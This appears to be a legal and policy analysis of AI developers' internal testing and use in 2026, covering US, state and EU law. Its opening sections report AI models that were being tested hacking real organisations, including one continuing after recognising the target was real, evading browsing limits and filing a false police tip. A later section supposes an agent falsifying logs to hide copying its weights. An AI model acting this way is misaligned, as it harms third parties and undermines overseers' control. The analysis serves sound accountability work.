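In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that models they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's models had also submitted unwanted forms to government websites. A model can do such things before release if its developer gives it internet access or fails to block it. Laws on hacking, false statements and negligence apply whether or not a product is on sale, so they could in principle cover the harm.

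### What the developers disclosed

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of unintended action by Claude. The model had run commands on an outside server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and evaded limits on its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies.

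In one case, on 18 July, Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page collected tips on unsolved murders for the Philadelphia police. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area" and left the name and contact fields blank, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). The tip went to the site's spam and never reached the police.

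CBS News (2026) reported that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable. They said in a statement, quoted in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families" and that companies must keep their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that police officials also met Anthropic's representatives.

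A test model had also submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the department processed none of them and that the model did not compromise the department's systems. Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

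Anthropic had disclosed more serious incidents in the summer. After OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its models had breached Hugging Face, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside company that helped run the tests, had left a connection open.

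In the worst case, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. In all four runs, the model recognised that the company was real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems. The third model, a research prototype that Anthropic did not plan to release generally, stopped once it concluded that its target was real. A law triggered by general release might never have applied to that prototype.

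In August, while gathering records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth break-in, from January, that its first search had missed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

The Hugging Face breach happened while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with its usual filters switched off. The models, one of them unreleased, broke in to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it five days before OpenAI explained the cause. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI, describes two other OpenAI incidents: a May incident involving RubyGems (a public code library) and a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

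### Hacking without a hacker

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 is the main federal law against hacking. Its broadest offence applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and so obtains information. The offence covers practically every computer connected to the internet.

The leading case on access is *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A Georgia police sergeant took money to look up a licence plate in a database that he was allowed to use for his work. The Supreme Court held that he had not violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because he was entitled to obtain the information, even though his purpose was improper. The Court compared access to a gate that is either up or down.

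Anyone could use the Philadelphia tip page and the visa form, so the act probably does not cover sending false answers through them. The private systems that Claude entered in the summer cases were closed to it, and websites that required a token or a fee probably were too. Claude broke Anthropic's restriction when it evaded the limits on its own browsing tool, but that is not by itself unauthorised access to anyone else's computer.

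Intent is the harder element to prove. A model is not a legal person, so a prosecutor would have to charge an employee or the company. A company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits at work and at least partly for its benefit, but normally only if the employee had the required intent. Anthropic's staff had told the models to attack imaginary companies, and believed the network was closed.

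In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a graduate student whose self-copying program crashed computers across the country. He had not meant to cause damage, but it was enough that he had meant the program to enter computers without permission. Anthropic's staff had not intended any unauthorized access.

The *Restatement of Agency*, an influential summary of American common law, treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it, so calling the model an "agent" does not solve the problem. If a human contractor had realised that the target was real and continued the attack, as Opus 4.7 did, a prosecutor could charge the contractor. The model's written reasoning is similar evidence of knowledge, but it does not prove what any person knew.

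An employee who saw a model inside a stranger's system and let it continue would be in a much worse legal position. Courts can also treat deliberate avoidance of the truth as knowledge, but carelessness is not enough. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first signs of internet access.

Victims can also sue under the act, usually if they lost at least $5,000 within a year. They must still prove a violation, including intent, and the act excludes claims for negligent design of software.

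### False statements

18 U.S.C. 1001 makes it a crime to "knowingly and willfully" make a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. That would cover a false statement on a visa application, but generally not a false tip to a city police department. Pennsylvania has its own offence, which applies to a person who pretends to give the police information about a crime while knowing that he or she has none.

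The Philadelphia tip closely matches the conduct that state law describes. But apparently no employee wrote the tip, asked for it or knew of it until September. Anthropic's instruction to perform tasks on random pages made a false submission more likely, but creating that risk is not the same as knowingly making a false statement. Federal officials called the use of government systems "fraudulent", but fraud also normally requires a person who intended to deceive.

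The federal statute applies more easily to what a company tells officials afterwards. Anthropic told the White House that the activity had stopped. If an executive had said this knowing it was false, they could have been prosecuted, even though no AI law required the company to report.

### Negligence

A plaintiff can win a negligence claim without proving intent, but must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused harm that the law compensates. The company that ran the test, acting through its employees, is the responsible party, not the model. Since January 2026, California law has barred a defendant that developed or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

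Anthropic's account would help a plaintiff. The company writes that checking all the routes to the internet and monitoring the tests in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It also describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, which suggests that people were careless.

Courts sometimes judge care by comparing the cost of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by its size. Six of the 141,006 runs led to a break-in, about 1 in 23,500. Suppose each break-in did $1 million of harm:

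$1,000,000 ÷ 23,500 ≈ $43 per run

The expected harm from a single run would hardly justify an hour of an engineer's time, but across all the runs it is $6 million, so even a $100,000 check of the network would have been worthwhile. A developer that tests on this scale could not easily defend skipping such a check by arguing that an accident in any one run was unlikely.

Such incidents also became more foreseeable during the summer. In January, a developer might have argued that nobody expected a model in a supposedly closed test to attack a real company. That argument was much weaker by August, when the test model submitted 19 of the visa applications, because Anthropic had already published its report on the three break-ins. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company has since deployed a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment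 and alerts a person. A plaintiff generally cannot use a later repair to prove earlier negligence, but such tools may raise the standard courts expect in future tests.

Responsibility is less clear when someone other than the developer runs the test. Anthropic could argue that Irregular shared the blame for the open connection, and a court could divide the damages between them. In another case, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests by the British government's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 exceeded the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, which was its standard practice at the time, so a claimant would probably pursue the institute before the developer.

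Many claims may fail because the harm was small. The police apparently lost little more than staff time to the false tip, and many states limit negligence claims for purely financial loss. A company that had to rebuild its systems or compensate its own customers would have a stronger case.

### Who had to report, and when

No general federal statute required Anthropic to report these events. California's duty to report certain AI incidents was in force, but it probably did not cover the police tip or the visa applications, which caused no serious harm. Arnold and Llerena (2026) concluded in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the state laws arguably did not require a report even for the Hugging Face breach. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, and the breach did not clearly meet the conditions for the fourth.

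Older data breach laws usually require the victim to report a breach. Every state requires companies to notify people after certain breaches of their personal data, but this duty falls on the company that held the data, not on whoever broke in. By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations in its report, and neither had noticed the intrusion, so neither could have reported it. In November, a White House task force discussed having critical sectors report AI-powered cyberattacks, according to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026). Such a requirement would have the same weakness if it applied only to victims.

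Anthropic reported the incidents fairly quickly once it discovered them. In July it found the three break-ins within a day of starting its search, began notifying the affected organisations three days later and published its account three days after that. It discovered the later incidents in late September, told the State Department on 8 October and published its report the next day. It took much longer to detect incidents in the first place, about two months for the police tip and at least three for the visa application in May. A reporting deadline that ran from discovery would not have made detection faster.

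On 9 October, the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force led by National Intelligence Director Jay Clayton, announced that AI companies must disclose incidents immediately and repair the damage. It called the process "not optional". In *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, Gold (2026) describes this as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI developers.

The statement named no statute or penalty. It mentioned a memorandum of understanding with the developers, apparently the September accord that Trump called "morally binding". A task force cannot create a legal duty by announcing one, although section 705 of the Defense Production Act might support a formal demand for the same information. The announcement still put pressure on companies, partly because Andrew Ferguson, a co-chair of the task force, also heads the FTC, which sent Anthropic and OpenAI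 its civil investigative demands five days later.

### Minimal impact, voluntarily disclosed

Anthropic replies that the October incidents had "minimal real-world impact" and that the company itself found them, notified the agencies and disclosed the incidents publicly. Developers also test models to find such behaviour before customers do. A law that punished every accident could discourage the kind of searches that uncovered these.

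That is a good argument against heavy penalties for the October cases, but a weaker one against outside inspection, because the impact depended partly on luck. A more plausible tip might have reached a detective, and the database that Opus 4.7 entered could have held medical records. Anthropic also began the search that uncovered the summer break-ins only after OpenAI had disclosed one.

Existing law provides more tools after something has gone wrong. A victim can sue and obtain test records through discovery, a grand jury can demand them while investigating a possible crime, and a court can order a company to stop a harmful practice. None of these powers entitles an official to check a developer's test network before the first run. Under section 6(b), the FTC could demand only a written description of the network.

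Arnold and Llerena point out that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. In a statement published by LawAI, Arnold calls for mandatory reporting, a power to investigate serious incidents and greater visibility into internal use. Without such rules, a developer that had not searched its records would have had no October incidents to disclose, and the Philadelphia police would still not know that an AI model sent the tip.

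## State and European laws that mention internal use

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models, and the California and New York laws expressly address risks from internal use. California's has been in force since January 2026, and the other two take effect at the start of 2027. The European Union's AI Act may also cover some internal use, but its wording is unclear about how much. These laws mainly require developers to assess risks, write down their procedures and report to officials. None requires a developer to get approval before it trains a frontier model or uses it internally.

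### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, on 29 September 2025. Its scope depends on three definitions in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. A frontier model is a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) whose training took more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started to train such a model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

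Training therefore triggers the law, and can do so on the first day of a run that the developer intends to take past the threshold. Most duties concerning internal use apply only to large frontier developers.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the developer's oversight. It must also describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a frontier model "or use it extensively internally".

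The law sets no minimum standard for these procedures. A developer could write that a senior manager will spend an hour on the test results before staff start using a new model, and it would probably comply as long as the manager did so. But the developer must make some promise about internal use, whereas it could stay silent if only the FTC's rules on deception applied. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version within 30 days. The state Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, which is a small sum for a company that trains frontier models.

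According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also evade the control of its developer or user, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

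The last of these covers the loss of control that Stix and colleagues feared. The definition does not mention faster AI research, so a developer whose models had doubled the pace of its research would have to discuss that only if it saw a connection to one of the listed dangers.

Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses and communicates in writing. This duty applies whether or not the use is "extensive".

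All frontier developers, including smaller ones, must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Developers must state in a report whether the incident was associated with internal use.

Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that uses deception to defeat its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. If an internal coding agent falsified its activity log to hide from a monitor that it was copying its own weights, the developer would probably have to report it. An agent openly ignoring an instruction probably would not qualify, because that involves no deception.

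The law also protects whistleblowers, but only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who finds evidence of such a risk while doing other work may not qualify. Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous way to report concerns, and must give those who report monthly updates on the investigation.

### What California can check

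Companies file their incident reports and internal-use summaries through the California Cybersecurity Integration Center. According to the California Legislature's summary of the act, both are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public cannot see what developers told the state about internal use in 2026, or whether officials questioned any of it. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report with anonymous, combined information about incidents, but the act requires no such report on the internal-use summaries.

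*Trust but Verify*, a 2026 report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy. Under this approach, the state trusts companies, which hold most of the expertise, to design their own risk management, while public bodies check their claims. One of the writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, and another Anthropic.

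The report came out in November 2026, more than ten months after the law took effect, but it still treats some basic matters as choices for the state to make, including how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort through incident information. Singer and colleagues conclude that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

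Checking is the weaker part of the arrangement so far. Kwon and Casper point out that the state receives summaries rather than test data, detailed methods or raw incident logs, and that the law provides no independent way to verify the summaries. If a developer ran 50 tests of whether an internal model would evade monitoring, and the model did so in three, the summary might say that the company found a low risk and added a safeguard. An official could compare that with the published framework, but could not see how hard the tests were or whether the safeguard would have stopped the three failures.

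Officials can pass reports to the governor, the legislature and the federal government. The Attorney General can also demand documents in an investigation, but usually needs a reason to open one, and a reassuring summary is unlikely to provide it.

The incidents of 2026 led to calls for a stronger law. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law after its own models hacked Hugging Face (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

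On 18 November the state published recommendations that go much further. The announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), calls for state standards to replace the companies' own and for independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Under the recommendations, the state could order a company to shut down a model in an emergency. It could also cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, which the announcement defines as a model designing its own successor without human input.

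Newsom had recently signed two laws that could help supply the testers. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. The shutdown power and the cap would need further legislation. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will have to decide whether to pursue them.

*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a newsletter on AI policy, cites the proposals while arguing that it is not too late for legislation. The cap would limit internal use unusually directly, but under the announcement's definition, it might not restrict anything yet. None of the research and development that Anthropic measured in August 2026 was fully autonomous. A rule that applied only when humans had no input would not cover a company whose researchers still approved each major step, even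 if AI did nearly everything in between.

### When use becomes "extensive"

SB 53 does not define "extensively". Kwon and Casper say the word could refer to how long staff have used the model, how much they use it, how closely it is connected to other systems, or how far the company relies on its output. Thirty thousand agents working on a company's internal platform would be extensive use by any of these measures, but ten researchers trying out a model for a week would not.

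Most of the difficult cases lie between these extremes. A model may start with ten researchers in March, spread to a hundred engineers in April and run most of the company's experiments by June, without anyone deciding to "use it extensively". The framework provides for a review as part of that decision, so gradual growth may not prompt one. Companies also have a reason to treat the early months as testing, and sometimes they will be right.

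A stricter definition would also have drawbacks. If the law counted any use by more than 20 employees, a developer could avoid it by keeping its most powerful model within a team of 19. Kwon and Casper accept that a badly drawn line could burden legitimate research. It might be better to require a review before a new model first receives certain permissions, such as changing production code or starting training runs. An auditor could check when a company granted such a permission.

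Changes to a model raise a similar problem. Under SB 53, each company's framework must state how the company decides that a frontier model has changed enough to require new disclosures. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains daily and connects to new tools throughout February. By March the system may have very different abilities, but if the company's criteria treat each change as minor, none triggers a disclosure.

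The difference might appear in the next quarterly summary, but only if the company had assessed the changed system. A company can also build several versions of an internal model that has passed an assessment, training each for a different task, and it decides whether each version needs its own assessment.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, became law in December 2025. The version the legislature passed that June would have barred large developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill after agreeing on amendments that removed this ban and brought the bill close to California's law. According to Kwon and Casper, the two laws' provisions on internal use are nearly identical, so New York has also left "extensively" undefined and will receive summaries rather than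 data.

New York also requires large frontier developers to register. Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with an office in the Department of Financial Services, and it must renew the statement every two years. Registration partly solves the circular problem that Kwon and Casper describe, because officials will know which companies the law covers without having to find them. But the register will list developers, not their models, so officials will not learn from it that a company has finished training a new model or that staff have begun to use it.

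New York also requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours of discovering them, while California allows 15 days. The shorter deadline will help officials respond to fast-moving incidents, but only if the developer has noticed them.

New York's law is narrower than California's in two ways. It has no equivalent protection for whistleblowers, and it covers only frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. The law may not cover a model that a company uses only at its San Francisco headquarters. If one engineer uses the model from a Manhattan office, the developer would struggle to argue that it operates the model entirely outside New York.

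AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups Illinois's SB 315 with these two laws because all three concern transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. SB 315 also requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. No other state had imposed this requirement when the governor signed the law in July 2026.

An early version of California's SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but its sponsors dropped that requirement to address opponents' objections, according to a bill analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). The sponsors also raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.

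Audits could test a summary against some of the evidence behind it. An auditor with access to test results, permission records and activity logs could find out when staff started using a model and whether the company reviewed it first. The audit's value will depend on that access and on the auditor's standard. If auditors only check whether a company followed its own framework, a developer with a lax framework can pass every year. The first audits are more than a year away, and Congress may override state laws on frontier models before then.

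### Models trained with less than 10^26 operations

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief architect, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Some of these models had advanced the frontier, and many were trained with far fewer operations. California's SB 53 and several other laws and bills use 10^26 operations as a threshold to identify the most capable models, so the disclosure raises the question of whether SB 53 covers Anthropic's models at all.

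The statutory definition is broader than pretraining. It counts the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to a preceding model. Suppose a developer spends 6 × 10^25 operations on pretraining and 5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning:

6 × 10^25 + 5 × 10^25 = 1.1 × 10^26

The result is a frontier model, although neither stage alone would have reached the threshold. McCandlish clarified that his figure includes later training, as backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong. If the figure had covered only pretraining, many Claude models might still have been over the threshold.

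The wording also seems to require a running total across versions. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then uses another 2 × 10^25 to improve it, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the new version counts as a frontier model. If Anthropic added up its figures the way the statute requires, most of the Claude models it released in 2026 are not frontier models under California law.

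Anthropic itself may still be a frontier developer, because a company becomes one by training, or starting to train, a single model above the threshold. McCandlish was describing only most of the year's models. In the same LessWrong discussion, Vladimir Nesov notes that the statement is consistent with Mythos and Fable having used more than 10^26, and guesses that they did. Anthropic's revenue is far above $500 million, and it published a compliance framework under SB 53 in December 2025, so it evidently regards itself as covered.

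The law therefore probably covers the developer but not most of its models, and the main duties apply model by model. Anthropic must summarise catastrophic risks from internal use "of its frontier models", publish a transparency report before it releases a new frontier model, and report incidents that involve one. None of these duties apply to a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, even if it writes most of the company's code. The false tip to the Philadelphia police came from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, so the law may not have applied to it however much harm the tip had done.

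Lawmakers deliberately excluded models below the compute threshold. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists their removal among the amendments that narrowed the bill. Lawmakers probably did not expect such models to advance the frontier so soon.

The public still learns more about Anthropic's internal models from the company than from the law. Also on 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which charts pretraining loss (a measure of how badly a newly pretrained model predicts text) and general capability over time. 机器之心 points out that the charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scores well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic has released. Kaplan published the charts because OpenAI's chief scientist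 had published similar ones, not because a statute required it. Whether SB 53 covers a model depends on how many operations Anthropic used to train it, not on its pretraining loss or general capability.

Lawyers had warned of this weakness. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, observes that computation is a proxy for capability and capability is a proxy for risk. As methods improve, a fixed threshold can miss more and more of the models that lawmakers had in mind. Nesov's estimates illustrate how this happens. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations, and newer methods achieve the same result with a third of the computation, a developer could now match it with

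3 × 10^26 ÷ 3 = 10^26

operations. That model would fall just outside SB 53, which requires more than 10^26. Both of the numbers he starts from are guesses, but a developer would need only a modest further improvement to stay clearly below the line.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, partly addressed this problem for a time. The version the state Senate passed in May 2024 also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Legislators later replaced that clause with a minimum training cost of $100 million, which narrowed the definition, and Newsom vetoed the bill. A capability test is more closely tied to a model's danger, but a developer may not know the result until training is over, and two honest developers could reach different answers.

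A lower threshold would be simpler, but David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, objected in late November 2026 to a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 FLOPs. He said it would impose costs on smaller developers and favour better-funded ones. He put leading models at roughly 10^27, a hundred times higher, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. According to McCandlish's statement, published four days later, most of the year's Claude models are at less than a tenth of Sacks's figure for leading models.

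Sacks's concern about cost also applies less in California, because the revenue test exempts smaller companies from the framework and the internal-use summaries. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises the two thresholds together for giving the law a clear and limited scope, though it acknowledges that the definition of a frontier model could be better.

The revenue test spares small businesses, but it also exempts a well-funded developer that depends entirely on internal use. A company that keeps its only model in-house may have nothing to sell. The American company Safe Superintelligence, for example, announced at its founding in 2024 that it would release no product until it had built a safe superintelligence. Such a company could raise $10 billion from investors, train a model well above 10^26 operations and use it for research for a year without reaching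 $500 million in revenue. California would treat it as a frontier developer but not a large one, and would not require a framework or summaries of internal use from it.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can verify this. A developer can estimate computation before training, but outsiders' estimates can apparently be far wrong. McCandlish said in his disclosure that people often overestimate the computation used for Anthropic's models. The department accepted comments only until 1 June, six months before that disclosure. It can only make recommendations, and any change needs a new statute. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust which developers it covered, but legislators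 removed that power.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act applies throughout the EU and can reach American companies. It distinguishes an AI model from an AI system. A model such as Claude becomes part of a system when a developer adds software, tools and permissions, for example to make a coding agent. Article 2 applies the Act to companies that place a general-purpose model "on the market" in the EU, and to those that place a system on the market or put it "into service". Putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union", which is the main reason to think that the Act covers internal use.

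Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) summarises a long memorandum on the question. Apollo tests models for scheming, and Stix and colleagues wrote their report on internal use there, so it was already concerned about the risks. Its summary still describes the question as open and gives arguments on both sides.

The paper identifies four ways the EU AI Act might cover internal use. A developer might put a system into service by making it available for its own use in the EU, or place it on the EU market by using it there in its own business. Having staff in the EU might make the company a "deployer", the Act's word for a person or organisation that uses an AI system professionally. Finally, if a system runs in California but employees in Dublin use its output, the Act might apply because the output is used in the EU.

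The own-use route is the strongest because it is based on the Act's definition of "putting into service". The market route is the weakest because a company that gives a tool to its own engineers has not supplied it to a market in any ordinary sense. All four routes require some connection with the EU. A developer whose staff, computers and use of the model are all in the United States could keep the model in-house without coming under the Act, at least until it decided to offer the model in Europe.

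One objection to applying the EU AI Act to internal use is that its most relevant duties, on assessing and reducing "systemic risk", apply to general-purpose models. Article 2 mentions putting AI systems into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing them on the market. On a literal reading, a company could use a model internally for years without triggering those duties.

Apollo Research answers by citing Recital 97, an explanatory passage that precedes the Act's articles. Under the recital, a model should count as placed on the market when its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Nearly every useful internal model has tools and permissions, and is therefore part of a system. Kwon and Casper also find this argument persuasive.

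But under an exception later in the recital, the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others, if the use does not affect people's rights. European courts use recitals to interpret a law but do not let them override its articles, so neither part of Recital 97 is conclusive.

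The European Commission, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, has adopted the recital's test. One example in its July 2025 guidelines of placing a model on the market is using the model for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to third parties, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but they indicate how the Commission is likely to read the Act.

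Whether a use is "essential" will often be debatable. Claude writes most of the code that Anthropic merges, including code for products the company sells, and Anthropic could hardly call that use inessential. A developer might more plausibly call a use inessential if the model only designs experiments for a successor two years from release. That kind of internal use is also the most worrying to people who fear that AI research will accelerate out of public view.

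Article 2(8), one of two articles that exempt research, excludes research, testing and development on a system or model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Apollo, like Kwon and Casper, reads this as covering only the period before any use, internal or external. On that reading, the exemption ends when staff begin to rely on the model for real work. But it is unclear which activities count as research, and a developer could argue that everything before the public launch is testing. The exemption would then cover almost the whole period of internal use.

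Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act excludes systems and models built and used for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. An AI company might claim that this covers a model used only by its researchers. Apollo Research argues that Recital 25 treats product-oriented research differently, and that improving a commercial model is product-oriented research. It cites EU chemicals law as a comparison, which limits scientific research to work under controlled conditions on a laboratory scale.

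Apollo's examples of exempt systems include "model organisms", which are models trained to misbehave so that researchers can study the misbehaviour, and a model that simulates how a fruit fly walks and flies. A general-purpose model that designs its commercial successor does not closely resemble either. But the Act does not define scientific research, and Apollo accepts that the Commission could read the term more broadly, perhaps to include very large-scale AI research.

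For the models it covers, the Act goes further than the state laws. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, has the high-impact capabilities that trigger the systemic-risk duties. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold based on its capabilities. Recital 111 counts computation used to generate synthetic training data, which California's definition does not mention.

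A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, even if training has not ended. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to demand information, evaluate models and fine providers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover. It can require a provider to reduce a serious systemic risk, to restrict a model's availability on the market, or to withdraw or recall the model. A recall would have little effect on a model that had never left the company, so the power to require a provider to reduce risk matters more for internal use.

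The voluntary Code of Practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, gives more detail on how companies can show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories agree to assess and reduce systemic risk "along the entire model lifecycle", including during development, and to report serious incidents even if they never release the model. They must assess a model again when its computation or its access to tools changes significantly. As in California, much depends on the company's own judgement. A provider updates its safety case when it has reasonable grounds to believe that changes have materially undermined it, and it may never reach that conclusion if the model changes in many small steps.

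The Code also requires a detailed report on each model, with test results and a description of its capabilities, when a company places the model on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that for purely internal models, regulators will mostly receive only the company's general safety framework. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with their reading of Recital 97. If a model counts as placed on the market once staff use it in an internal system, the detailed report should be due then, perhaps months before customers can try the model. Otherwise, the Commission may have to wait until the launch to receive the report.

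## Bills in Congress and the dispute over regulating development

Members of Congress have proposed several laws on frontier models, some of which would apply while a developer is training a model or using it in-house. None had become law by 5 December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 and its unfinished bills lapse then, so most sponsors will probably have to reintroduce theirs.

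### A ban that applies only outside the company

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025. It would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy for AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The bill defines a developer as anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" such a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce, including by taking steps to start a training run. Developers would have to take part in the programme and, on request, hand over their code, training data and model weights. A developer that refused would owe at least $1 million a day.

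The bill also bans developers from deploying a system unless they have met these duties. It defines "deploy" as releasing, selling or otherwise providing access to a system "outside the custody of the developer", so the ban doesn't cover internal use. If the Energy Department asked for the weights of a model kept in-house and discovered that the model was good at designing pathogens, the developer's researchers could still use it, because the bill gives the department no power to stop them.

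Even the ban on release depends on a developer's cooperation. A developer that takes part and answers every request may release its model whatever the tests find, although Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, described the bill as requiring testing and approval. The department would use the results mainly to advise Congress. It would have to recommend permanent rules within 360 days and develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, potentially including nationalisation.

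The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from advanced AI, published a supportive analysis of the bill, *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025). MIRI values the bill because it would build an institution that keeps the government informed, which is most of what the bill would achieve before a model is released. The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, and the bill tracker Legisletter lists no later action.

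### What the FRONTIER Act covers

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft was 269 pages long, according to *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* by the American Action Forum, a market-oriented think tank. On 23 July they introduced a much shorter successor, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026). It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations, counts later training towards it, and sorts developers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months.

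| Developer | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | No minimum | No minimum | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also register, publish a safety framework, have a yearly audit and report on risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also give a licensed outside organisation continuing access |

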